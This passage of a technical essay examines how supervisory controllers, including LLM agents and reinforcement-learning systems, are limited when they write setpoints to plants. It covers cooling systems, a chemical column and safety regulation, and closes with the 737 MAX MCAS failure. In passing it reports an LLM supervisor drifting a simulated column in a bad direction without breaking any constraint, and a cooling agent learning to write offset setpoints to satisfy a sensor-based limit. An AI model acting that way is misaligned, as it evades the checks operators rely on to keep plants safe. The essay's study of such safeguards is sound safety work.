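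A selector, like the gate, works on the values it receives at one moment. If an agent let its measurement drift a little further every five minutes without bringing the plant near another constraint, the selector would have no conflict to resolve. Giving each agent a fixed setpoint in its prompt provides some protection against this drift, in the same way as the clarified instruction for the distillation column.

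### Checking a whole plan in advance

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, also simulate each proposal before carrying it out. One agent proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, and a validation agent compares it with the limits. If the action fails this check, another agent turns the reasons into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. If no action passes within the permitted number of attempts, control goes to a cautious fallback rule or to a person. When the distillation gate blocks a proposal, it logs the block and applies the last accepted target instead of asking for another proposal.

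The method goes back to *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), a study of a fairly simple control task. Rejecting faulty actions and prompting the model again raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo from 60 to 85 percent, and GPT-4o exceeded 99 percent. These figures measure the accuracy of individual actions, so a policy could still score well if each step was acceptable but together they led in a bad direction.

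Vyas and Mercangöz apply their framework to two problems. In one, a plant has a fault, and the language model has to find a route back to normal operation through a diagram of permitted states and transitions. It submits the whole route before the plant moves, so the checks can judge the full sequence of steps. On 180 randomly generated diagrams with up to 25 states, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always produced a valid route within five rounds of correction. The distillation supervisor sets only one pair of targets at a time, so there is no planned sequence to check at each write.

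The other problem uses a laboratory rig with two heaters and a simulated copy of it. The language model has to keep the average temperature at a target while a persistent disturbance affects the heaters unequally. It sets the heater powers directly, with no lower control loop. Vyas and Mercangöz report performance similar to an ordinary PID controller's, and they found the correction rounds critical for coping with the rig's nonlinear behaviour. The failures they analyse include responses that ignored instructions and rough approximations of the heating equations.

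This result looks better than the language model's record when writing setpoints to PID controllers on the column, but the plants are hardly comparable. Holding one average temperature with two heaters is much easier than controlling two compositions that respond almost identically to both flows. The result therefore does not show that setting actuators directly is safer than writing setpoints.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

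In the distillation runs, the measurements were correct and the target moved. In 2026, RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, tested the reverse, with measurements that became wrong. According to etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site, AI agents in a simulated sawmill had to monitor a drying kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within predetermined limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

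The short report does not name the models or give the number of runs, so it provides no basis for estimating a failure rate or comparing models. The trial is part of a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* lists the project as running from April 2026 to April 2029, so further results may follow.

Limits on setpoints do not protect against a drifting thermometer. Suppose the thermometer in the heated vessel starts to read too high, by an extra 0.1 °C every minute. The PI controller keeps the reading at 60 °C, so after 50 minutes the liquid is at about 55 °C. The reading is still on target, so the supervisor has no reason to change the setpoint. A simulation that starts from the false reading would not predict a problem either.

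The evidence is in the heater command, which is now only 35 percent when keeping the vessel at 60 °C should take 40. A supervisor could detect this if it received the heater command and had an expected value to compare it with. Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, told etn.se that an agent's usefulness depends on what its tools let it see, and the danger it poses on what they let it do. RISE is therefore working on adding context to sensor data, such as where a sensor sits, what it measures and which values are plausible there, since a reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but indicates a serious fault in a refrigeration system.

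## How working plants and their rules limit setpoint writes

Google and DeepMind have twice used an AI system to control cooling equipment in working buildings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors in a Google data centre every five minutes and sends back the combination of actions that its neural networks predict will use the least energy. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted the method for a university's chiller plant and for a complex with shops, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

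Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplies learning controllers to chemical plants. One has run a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. Several others work together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

The table compares these installations with two older practices, predictive control in refineries and the regulation signals that grid operators send to power stations. The last two rows give typical values, not those of one site.

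| System | Write period | Range limits | Written together | Speed of lower loops | When the supervisor is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (2018) | 5 minutes | narrowed on purpose; values not published | not published | not published | on-site rules take over |
| Commercial buildings (2022) | 5 minutes | published for one site | 12 values | about 5 minutes for water flow; others not published | rule-based controller takes over |
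| ENEOS column | not published | values not published | 2 valves | not published | ordinary control system, with operators |
| Fadhili gas plant | not published | not published | several agents; number of values not published | not published | not published |
| Refinery predictive control | about 1 minute | high and low limit per setpoint, plus a cap on each move | a few to several dozen | seconds to minutes | loops keep their last setpoints |
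| Grid regulation | 2 to 6 seconds | a band around each generator's schedule | all participating generators | seconds to minutes | generators return to schedule; local governors still respond to frequency |

Grid operators write setpoints up to 150 times as often as the two cooling systems do. A steam power station can take minutes to follow a setpoint, so there is no timescale separation between the writes and the station's response. But operators can move each generator only within a narrow band around its schedule and at a limited rate, and fixed participation factors tie the generators' setpoints together.

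The commercial buildings allow a much wider range of setpoints. At the site with published limits, each chiller's temperature setpoint can be anywhere from 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C), and the agent can choose different values for different chillers. But the agent writes setpoints only every five minutes, and Luo and colleagues estimate that the water flow reaches a new setpoint in roughly that time, so in that loop, at least, the agent mostly chooses where the flow settles.

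These buildings are still the main evidence for learned setpoints in commercial cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes them as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning because the controller may have been predictive, although Luo and colleagues describe their own learning algorithm as similar to that system. The distinction matters little for setpoint authority, because either kind of controller turns sensor readings into new actions every five minutes.

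### Valve positions or setpoints

Gamble and Gao use "direct control" for a system whose actions take effect without a person carrying them out, whereas Yokogawa uses it for AI that sets the manipulated variable, its term for the actuator command. Yokogawa (2022) reserves the name "autonomous control" for such AI in its announcement of the first trial at the Yokkaichi column. It lists separately the AI products that enter set values into existing automatic loops or suggest them to operators. It also describes advanced process control, the industry's usual name for predictive control and related methods, as giving set values to PID loops in real time.

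The evidence suggests that the AI at the ENEOS column issued valve commands. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators then typed the AI's values for the manipulated variables into the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, before the AI took over.

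Two other accounts from Yokogawa staff make it less clear whether the AI sends setpoints or valve commands. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant recalls that operators had adjusted a controller's set point every 10 to 15 minutes. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, credit the AI with "setpoint adjustments". Yokogawa's project documents are more specific and agree with what an ENEOS manager told a conference in 2026, so it is more likely that the AI sends valve commands.

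The ENEOS controller is therefore not a supervisor in the sense of the claim about setpoints. It replaced people who moved valves by hand, and its owners openly gave it control authority over those valves. But a valve command often goes to a positioner, a small feedback device that moves the valve stem to the requested opening, so a valve position can itself be a setpoint for a lower loop that usually settles within seconds.

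Yokogawa (2025) reports that coordinated agents at Fadhili "directly and autonomously control and optimize" the unit that removes acid gases with an amine solution. Neither this announcement nor Engineer Live's *AI agency* specifies whether the agents write setpoints or valve positions. Yokogawa calls the agents "autonomous control AI", the term it used in 2022 for AI that writes manipulated variables, which makes valve commands more likely.

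Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* lists both a "Direct Control" mode and a "PID Setpoint Control" mode for its reinforcement-learning controller, so the algorithm's name does not show whether the controller writes setpoints. It also advertises control periods from 0.01 seconds. If the setpoint mode can run that fast, it could write 2,000 setpoints within the example loop's 20-second time constant. The 0.01-second figure is the vendor's claim about what the product can do, and no plant in the table is known to use it that way.

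### How the building system checks a setpoint

Luo and colleagues publish enough detail to follow a single write in the commercial buildings.

1. The agent reads 50 values from the plant and has about a minute to decide.
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of the 12 values it controls. While doing so, it discards any combination that breaks one of 59 fixed constraints on the actions.
3. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each remaining combination and its effect on 24 constrained quantities over the next 15 minutes. The agent discards a combination if the average prediction, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, crosses a limit.
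4. The agent usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5 percent of cycles it instead tries a promising combination about which they disagree.
5. The building-management system runs its own safety checks and may alter the values before passing them to the equipment.

The fixed constraints and the building system's own checks do not depend on the neural networks, but between those two steps the agent uses the same networks' predictions both to approve actions and to rank them. If the networks wrongly predict that a combination saves energy and stays within the limits, the agent will prefer that combination. Searching 100,000 candidates makes the agent more likely to find such an error. The penalty for disagreement among the ten networks helps only when they err in different ways.

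Luo and colleagues report that the plant stayed within the predicted limits most of the time, about as often as it did under the old rule-based controller. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

In the data centres, the AI runs in the cloud and checks each action against constraints the operators have defined. The on-site control system then checks the action against its own list of constraints. This local check remains in place if the cloud or the connection fails. Gamble and Gao do not publish either list, so outsiders cannot judge how many bad actions would pass the cloud check but fail the local one.

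### Limits on range, step and switching

Of the 12 values in the commercial-building trials, seven are setpoints for temperature, flow or pressure, and five are the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. Some of the published ranges are much more restrictive than others. The cooling towers' temperature setpoint can be anywhere from 40 to 100 °F, so most of the limits on it have to come from other constraints.

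The agent also has a maximum step size for each setpoint, though Luo and colleagues do not give the values. Because the agent writes every five minutes, these maximums also limit how fast the setpoints can change.

To avoid frequent cycling, a chiller may not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the agent would need to know whether the remaining chillers could meet demand for two hours, but its networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules for this decision. They also excluded the chillers' starting order from the trial, since it can change only every few weeks. These two decisions are the slowest in the plant, so a rule covering only frequent writes would have missed the ones the agent was least able to judge.

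The 59 action constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted combination of actions. The agent then returned control to the old rules until the engineers had found the conflict. At other times, the engineers noticed that the old controller was doing things the agent could not, and relaxed the agent's limits. The facility managers had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form. The range of permitted setpoints was therefore partly provisional, and people revised it while the system was operating.

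A setpoint's value may mislead anyone checking it if a sensor is miscalibrated. To save energy, the agent sometimes tried to supply water at the 45 °F upper limit. One chiller's internal sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common supply pipe, so a chiller setpoint of 45 °F produced 43 °F water in the pipe. The agent learned to write 47 °F to get 45 °F water there.

Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction, and it did satisfy the constraint, which applies to the pipe sensor's reading. But if the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water really was at 47 °F. Their data also show chiller sensor readings jumping after a recalibration. If a technician had corrected the 2-degree difference while the setpoint was 47 °F, the supply temperature would have risen above its limit until the agent or the building system responded.

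The agent's policy for choosing setpoints also changed every day during the trials, because the system retrained its networks daily on all the data collected so far. Engineers revised the software between the agent and the equipment several times. Inspecting only the chillers' own controllers would not have revealed any of these changes.

### From typed values to automatic control

ENEOS and Yokogawa relied more on checks before commissioning. They trained the AI controller on a simulator of the column, then compared its proposed actions with past operating data and experienced operators' judgement. According to Control Global, operators spent the next six months reviewing each recommendation and manually entering the ones they accepted. The controller began writing to the DCS itself only after this period, within rule-based limits whose values ENEOS has not published.

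Typing also slows writes down and makes them harder to coordinate. In Yokogawa's account, ENEOS staff explain that the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. Ending the typing therefore removed a practical limit on how often setpoints change and how closely the valve movements are coordinated. If the AI now moves the valves faster or more closely together than the operators did, the six-month review provides little evidence about those movements.

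During the first 35 days of automatic control, some operators called to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The existing alarms stayed in place throughout, as did the interlocks, which automatically block or stop equipment under set conditions, regardless of the controller's output.

Donepudi and colleagues place the AI on a separate station above the DCS and link the two through OPC, a standard interface for exchanging industrial data. The AI's commands therefore pass through the DCS, where engineers can apply limits and alarms. At Fadhili, Yokogawa also integrated the agents with the existing DCS, after simulator tests and a three-phase rollout.

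Yokogawa also checked the ENEOS controller against the Japanese government's guidelines for evaluating AI reliability in plants, according to its vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). Yokogawa's own account says that one of its managers and one of the customer's had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. Checking a product against guidelines that its vendor helped to write is not an independent review, even though the committee members know the subject well. Tanoguchi calls for third-party guidelines to regulate what vendors deliver.

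### Switching the AI off

In the commercial buildings, control alternated each day between the AI and the old rule-based controller so the researchers could compare energy use in similar weather. This also exercised the fallback repeatedly over three months. The AI lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building-management system, could each remove it manually, and someone at Trane had to turn a switch before it could resume.

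Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. A supervisor that has been disconnected can still leave the plant warm, cold or short of running equipment, and the old controller has to recover from that state.

Gamble and Gao describe an automatic return to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. This is more complicated than holding the last setpoint, but the last setpoint may be the reason for switching the supervisor off. In the heated vessel, for example, if the supervisor had set the loop to 72 °C to get full power, the loop would go on heating the liquid to 72 °C after the supervisor was switched off.

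ENEOS staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for this column used to mean people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023) quotes an ENEOS executive who lists the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's severe challenges. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that is becoming scarcer and that operators no longer practise daily while the AI is running.

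A generator has a more independent fallback, a governor that measures the grid's frequency locally and adjusts the turbine even if the central signal stops. But none of these fallbacks starts automatically if the supervisor gradually moves the plant in a bad direction without breaking a constraint, as the language model did on the simulated distillation column.

### What a clean operating record is worth

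These installations show which limits plant owners have been willing to accept, but not that the limits are safe. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager responsible, reported at Yokogawa's user conference in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Control Global published the account with Yokogawa's sponsorship. Even if his report is accurate, four years is a short time for estimating the risk of a rare accident.

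If serious problems occur at random and at a constant rate, then after n years without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n per year. Four years without a serious problem therefore rule out only rates above 0.75 per year, or one every 16 months. The calculation also assumes that the plant and the controller stay the same.

It is unclear whether the controller stayed the same. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model had remained in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In a later customer account, it reported that a new version of the model, with better stability, had started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different periods, but it is still unclear how long any single version ran.

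Almost all the savings figures come from the companies that sell or run the systems. Google reports that cooling is about 30 percent more efficient than before the AI. Yokogawa reports that ENEOS uses 40 percent less steam to maintain the column's level, a figure that doesn't cover the rest of the plant. At Fadhili, Yokogawa reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and about 5 percent in power, but a detailed evaluation is still under way.

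The developers also reported the commercial-building savings, 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the mixed-use complex, but their comparison here is stronger. They alternated the two controllers and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. Trane had also improved the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on. The savings are still not evidence of safety, because a system can save energy by running closer to its limits.

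Newer products may come with even less information to examine. Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing industrial agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions", but it doesn't describe any limits on what those agents may write.

### When a setpoint change counts as a change to the plant

Regulators have dealt with changing setpoints for decades, mostly with human operators and conventional controllers in mind. The table shows the kind of limit each rule imposes.

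| Rule or guidance | Range | Frequency | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety management standard | yes, through limits that each employer records | no limit on writes | no general limit |
| US nuclear licences | yes, including reviewed trip settings | limits on heating and cooling rates, not on writes | some limits combine several plant conditions |
| IEC 61511 | indirectly, through independent shutdown | no limit on writes | separates control from safety, but not one control loop from another |
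| 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology | no numerical limit | no numerical limit | no numerical limit |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard covers plants that hold more than specified quantities of hazardous chemicals. Employers must record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them. They must also have a written procedure for managing changes, other than replacements in kind, to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making such a change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

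According to OSHA's non-mandatory guidance to the standard, operators need the freedom to adjust a process within its established limits, but operating outside those limits requires a management-of-change review. Suppose the vessel's recorded limits are 50 and 70 °C. An operator who wants to run it at 71 °C, even once, needs a review. A supervisor that has already passed its own review can write a new setpoint within the limits every second without another review.

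The first installation of such a supervisor would call for a review, since the same guidance lists revisions to computer programs among the changes to manage. It is less clear how this applies to a supervisor that retrains every day, like the one in the commercial buildings. A chemical plant could treat each retrained model as a program revision, which would mean 365 reviews a year. It could instead review the retraining procedure once, but it would then be approving policies that nobody has seen yet. OSHA wrote the standard in 1992, and its text does not address learned models.

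Under the standard, an employer could use the review to set a maximum write frequency or to limit which setpoints may move together, but doesn't have to. Because the standard requires employers to record safe limits for individual quantities, the obvious result is a range limit. However, as the distillation column showed, values that are safe for each setpoint can be unsafe in combination.

### Settings in a nuclear licence

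In the US, a nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the values at which automatic protection must act. Operators must choose these trip settings so that the protection corrects an abnormal condition before the plant exceeds a safety limit. To change a listed value, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews.

Unlike an ordinary setpoint, a trip setting is not a target for any controller. In the vessel, it would be the temperature at which a separate switch cuts the heater's power. But the law does treat this one stored number as part of the approved plant, even though changing it requires no new hardware or code. A supervisor that could write trip settings could widen its own permitted range, so blocking those writes matters more than any limit on its other writes.

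Technical specifications can also limit how fast plant conditions change and which combinations are allowed. For a common type of pressurised-water reactor, the commission's standard version limits how fast the reactor coolant may heat up or cool down, and it restricts combinations of reactor power, coolant temperature and pressure. These resemble ramp and joint limits, but they apply to the plant's state rather than to its setpoints. A supervisor could rewrite a setpoint every second without breaking them, as long as the coolant temperature changed slowly enough and the combination stayed within bounds.

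Unlike counting writes, this restrains any sequence of setpoints that produces a dangerous rate of change, including a single large step. But someone must know in advance which rates and combinations are dangerous, and be able to measure them.

### Safety systems that the supervisor cannot write to

IEC 61511 is an international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems use sensors, logic and final devices, such as shut-off valves, to bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a threshold. The ordinary control system must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless it also meets the standard's requirements.

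A second thermometer in the vessel could open a relay and cut the heater's power at 80 °C. No setpoint could then keep the heater on above that temperature, even if the supervisor had learned to reproduce full manual control through the PI loop. Below 80 °C, the relay would not restrict how often the supervisor rewrote the setpoint, how far it moved it, or which other loops it adjusted at the same time.

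A supervisor can still weaken this protection without altering it, by making the plant need it more often. Engineers use the term "demand" for each time the safety system must act. Suppose the relay fails on one demand in 100. With one demand every ten years, the vessel would overheat about once in 1,000 years. If an AI that works closer to the limit causes one demand a year, the vessel would overheat about once in 100 years. IEC 61511 assesses the reliability of safety functions that face at most one demand a year differently from that of functions that face more. A plant that adds a supervisor therefore needs to check whether its old estimate of the demand rate still holds.

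The standard also limits how reliable an engineer may assume an ordinary control system to be. If the system does not meet the standard, the engineer must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours on average, or about 11 years. By the calculation used for ENEOS, demonstrating even that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure.

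### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether a given use justifies them, test and govern the system, and keep human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

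They also favour sending data out of the control network to an AI system over giving the system standing access to the network. A plant can easily follow this advice if the AI only monitors equipment or advises operators. But a supervisor needs a path back to the controllers, so its owners have to protect that path and decide which values can be sent over it.

The guidance sets no maximum range, write frequency or number of setpoints for any plant. The same limits could hardly suit both a power grid and a chemical reactor. But without limits, operators can follow every principle and still not know whether a supervisor they tested at one write every five minutes remains acceptable at one write a second.

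When a rule does specify how often something must happen, it can set a minimum rate rather than a maximum. In a power grid, a supervisor that responds too slowly can be dangerous. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, requires grid operators to collect the data behind their regulation signals at least every six seconds.

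## The Boeing 737 MAX, where limited commands accumulated

Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX with an automatic function that could move part of the tail by only a limited amount at a time. But the function could act repeatedly, and nothing limited the total movement. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 near Jakarta in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

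The function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose tilt determines whether the aircraft tends to raise or lower its nose. Pilots adjust this tilt, called the trim, with switches on the control wheel. For quicker changes, they push or pull the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer.

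According to a preliminary review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow at a high angle of attack. The engines were larger than the previous model's and mounted further forward. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and if it is too high, the wings lose lift. MCAS responded to a high angle by tilting the stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilots had to pull the column harder. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

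### A limit on each activation

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. One activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and by less at high speed, where the same tilt has a stronger effect.

The limit had been lower earlier in development. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, says the first software had values only for high speed. Boeing added low-speed values during flight tests because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The maximum per activation reportedly rose from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

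If the pilots did nothing, MCAS moved the stabilizer once and returned it when the angle of attack had fallen far enough. If they pressed the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds after they released the switches, if the measured angle was still high, it could move the stabilizer up to another 2.5 degrees from its position at that time.

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, this design assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to trim. But any press, however short, reset the function. With the flaps up, the switches move the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, so a one-second press recovered 0.2 degrees and allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees nose-down. Undoing one full activation would have taken 12.5 seconds of pressing.

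Boeing had also relaxed an older protection. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing modified one of the switches that provide this protection.

### Twenty-six activations on Lion Air 610

Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, and only one of the computers ran MCAS on a given flight. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor gave wrong readings because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. About three minutes before MCAS first acted, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3.

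From 23:25:27 UTC until the recording ended at 23:31:54, MCAS activated 26 times, about once every 15 seconds. AirInsight, an aviation news site, gives the same count. KNKT lists stabilizer positions in units equal to degrees, on a scale that runs from 0 at full nose-down to 17.1.

For the first five minutes, the captain countered the activations by trimming nose-up. After his corrections, the recorded position was mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units. The durations in KNKT's chronology add up to about 96 seconds for the first 21 activations and about 125 seconds for the crew's presses of the trim switches. At 0.27 degrees per second, the activations moved the stabilizer roughly 26 degrees nose-down in total, which is ten times the limit for one activation and more than the stabilizer's entire range. At 0.2 degrees per second, the crew moved it back roughly 25 degrees.

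At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The next minute went as follows.

| Time (UTC) | Stabilizer command | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30:49 | first officer trims nose-up for 3 seconds | 5.4 |
| 23:31:00 | automatic nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | automatic nose-down for about 3 seconds, then nose-up for 1 second | 2.9 |
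| 23:31:19 | nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | automatic nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | automatic nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

No activation in the table moved the stabilizer by more than about 2.1 degrees, so each one stayed within the limit. Together they moved it down by about 5.7 degrees, while the first officer's trimming moved it back by about 0.6. In less than a minute, the stabilizer had moved a net 5.1 degrees, twice the limit for one activation, and was close to the end of its travel.

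The first officer was also pulling on the column. The recorded force rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93, but the elevators could no longer balance the stabilizer. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated for the last time one second before the flight data recorder stopped.

The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault. They set the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and landed at their destination. The switches could stop the accumulation completely, but using them depended on the crew recognising what was happening. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' operating manual. KNKT also found failings in Lion Air's maintenance and in how the accident crew worked together, so the missing limit on the total was one cause among several.

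### Why the safety assessment stopped at one activation

JATR reports that Boeing considered repeated false activations and concluded that they were no worse than a single one. Boeing reasoned that the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each activation, so the next would start from the same position as the first.

The conclusion follows from the premise, but a small shortfall in each correction would undermine it. If the crew had stopped trimming one second too early after each of 26 activations, the uncorrected movement would have added up to 5.2 degrees, more than two full activations produce.

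The assessment also relied on pilots to cut each activation short. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moves the stabilizer just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. JATR found no studies to support these times, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. Test pilots who know which fault is coming are a poor guide to how a crew will react to several warnings at once. On Lion Air 610, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's column almost continuously.

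Regulations require manufacturers to show that an aircraft handles acceptably when it is out of trim. Boeing demonstrated this for 0.6 degrees, the distance the pilots' switches move the stabilizer in three seconds. MCAS moved it faster and would have covered 0.8 degrees in the same time. The final displacement on Lion Air 610 was more than eight times what Boeing had tested.

Boeing also did not repeat the safety analysis after adding the low-speed values. JATR found that the analysis covered an earlier software revision with only the high-speed values, and that Boeing saw no need to update it because it regarded high speed as the critical case. That may have been reasonable for one activation, since the stabilizer is more powerful at high speed. But with repeated activations, a larger allowance also lets the stabilizer move farther each time the pilots release the switches.

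JATR concluded that MCAS lacked features that would have contained the effects of a failure, such as a comparison between sensors or a limit on its authority. The reviewers believe that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer, and that analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. In a passage quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT likewise found that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and that, together with the repeated activations, they did not fit the hazard class of "Major" that Boeing had assigned.

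### What the redesign limits

The FAA accepted a redesign in November 2020. Three of the changes correspond to different kinds of limit.

| Change | Kind of limit | Probable effect on Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors | information | no activation, because the sensors differed by 21 degrees |
| One activation per high-angle event | frequency | at most one activation instead of 26 |
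| MCAS switches off if the stabilizer moves too far from its starting position | cumulative range | no repeat of the final minute, even if the other two changes had failed |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the new software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Otherwise it uses the median of the two current readings and the value it used last time, which filters out small oscillations in one sensor.

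This protection has a gap because MCAS continues with one sensor if the electronics detect that the other's circuit has failed. An undetected fault in the remaining sensor could then cause a false activation. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable, and the other two limits would still apply.

MCAS now activates a second time only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen above it again. Pressing the trim switches no longer resets it. MCAS may still resume after the pilots interrupt it if the angle keeps rising, but its total nose-down movement during one high-angle event must stay within the allowance for a single activation, at most 2.5 degrees. The limit was also 2.5 degrees before the accidents, but it applied to each activation. On Lion Air 610, the stall warning on the left side never stopped after 23:23:04, which suggests that the false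 reading stayed high throughout and would have counted as one event.

Several genuine high-angle events could still move the stabilizer further each time. The third change therefore measures how far the stabilizer is from its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and a related trim function switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA expects the other changes to keep MCAS from ever reaching this limit.

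The redesign also lets each flight control computer check the other's trim commands. If their calculations differ for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over. Because both calculations use the same sensor data, the check catches a fault in a computer but not a false sensor reading.

In its final review, the FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The limit therefore has to work without the crew's corrections, which the old assessment had counted as part of it.

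Without MCAS, the aircraft does not meet the rules on column feel. JATR reports that test turns with the whole trim function inoperative showed no unsafe behaviour up to about twice the force of gravity, but it questioned whether the certification tests had covered enough conditions. For this aircraft, losing MCAS appears much less dangerous than letting it act repeatedly without a limit. Switching off could be the wrong choice for a supervisor that a plant needs to stay stable.

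### Cumulative limits on setpoints

MCAS moved the 737 MAX's stabilizer directly, so it had control authority from the start. The case is therefore not evidence that writing setpoints amounts to control. MCAS was also a fixed rule with no AI, and it responded to a false reading as its designers had specified. The case is relevant because the way its commands added up does not depend on what produced them or on whether they went to an actuator or a setpoint.

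The old limit on MCAS worked like a step limit measured from the present position, and like the step limit on the heated vessel, it restrained less as commands became more frequent. A cumulative limit measures the change from a reference that the supervisor cannot move. For example, the setpoint might have to stay within 3 degrees of the last value an operator confirmed, however many writes the supervisor made. Comparing each target with the specification, as suggested for the distillation column, would enforce such a limit.

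The protection depends on when the reference resets. If a program reset the vessel's reference to the current setpoint every hour, the supervisor could move the setpoint by 72 degrees in a day without breaking the 3-degree limit. The redesigned MCAS resets its reference only after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold, either of which suggests that the episode is over. For a setpoint, an operator's confirmation could serve the same purpose, provided the operator looks at the plant first.

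Engineers also have to decide whether to limit net displacement or total travel. During the captain's five minutes of corrections, the stabilizer travelled roughly 50 degrees in total, up and down, but stayed near its starting position. A limit on net displacement would have done little until the final minute, while a limit on MCAS's total nose-down travel could have stopped it within the first few activations.

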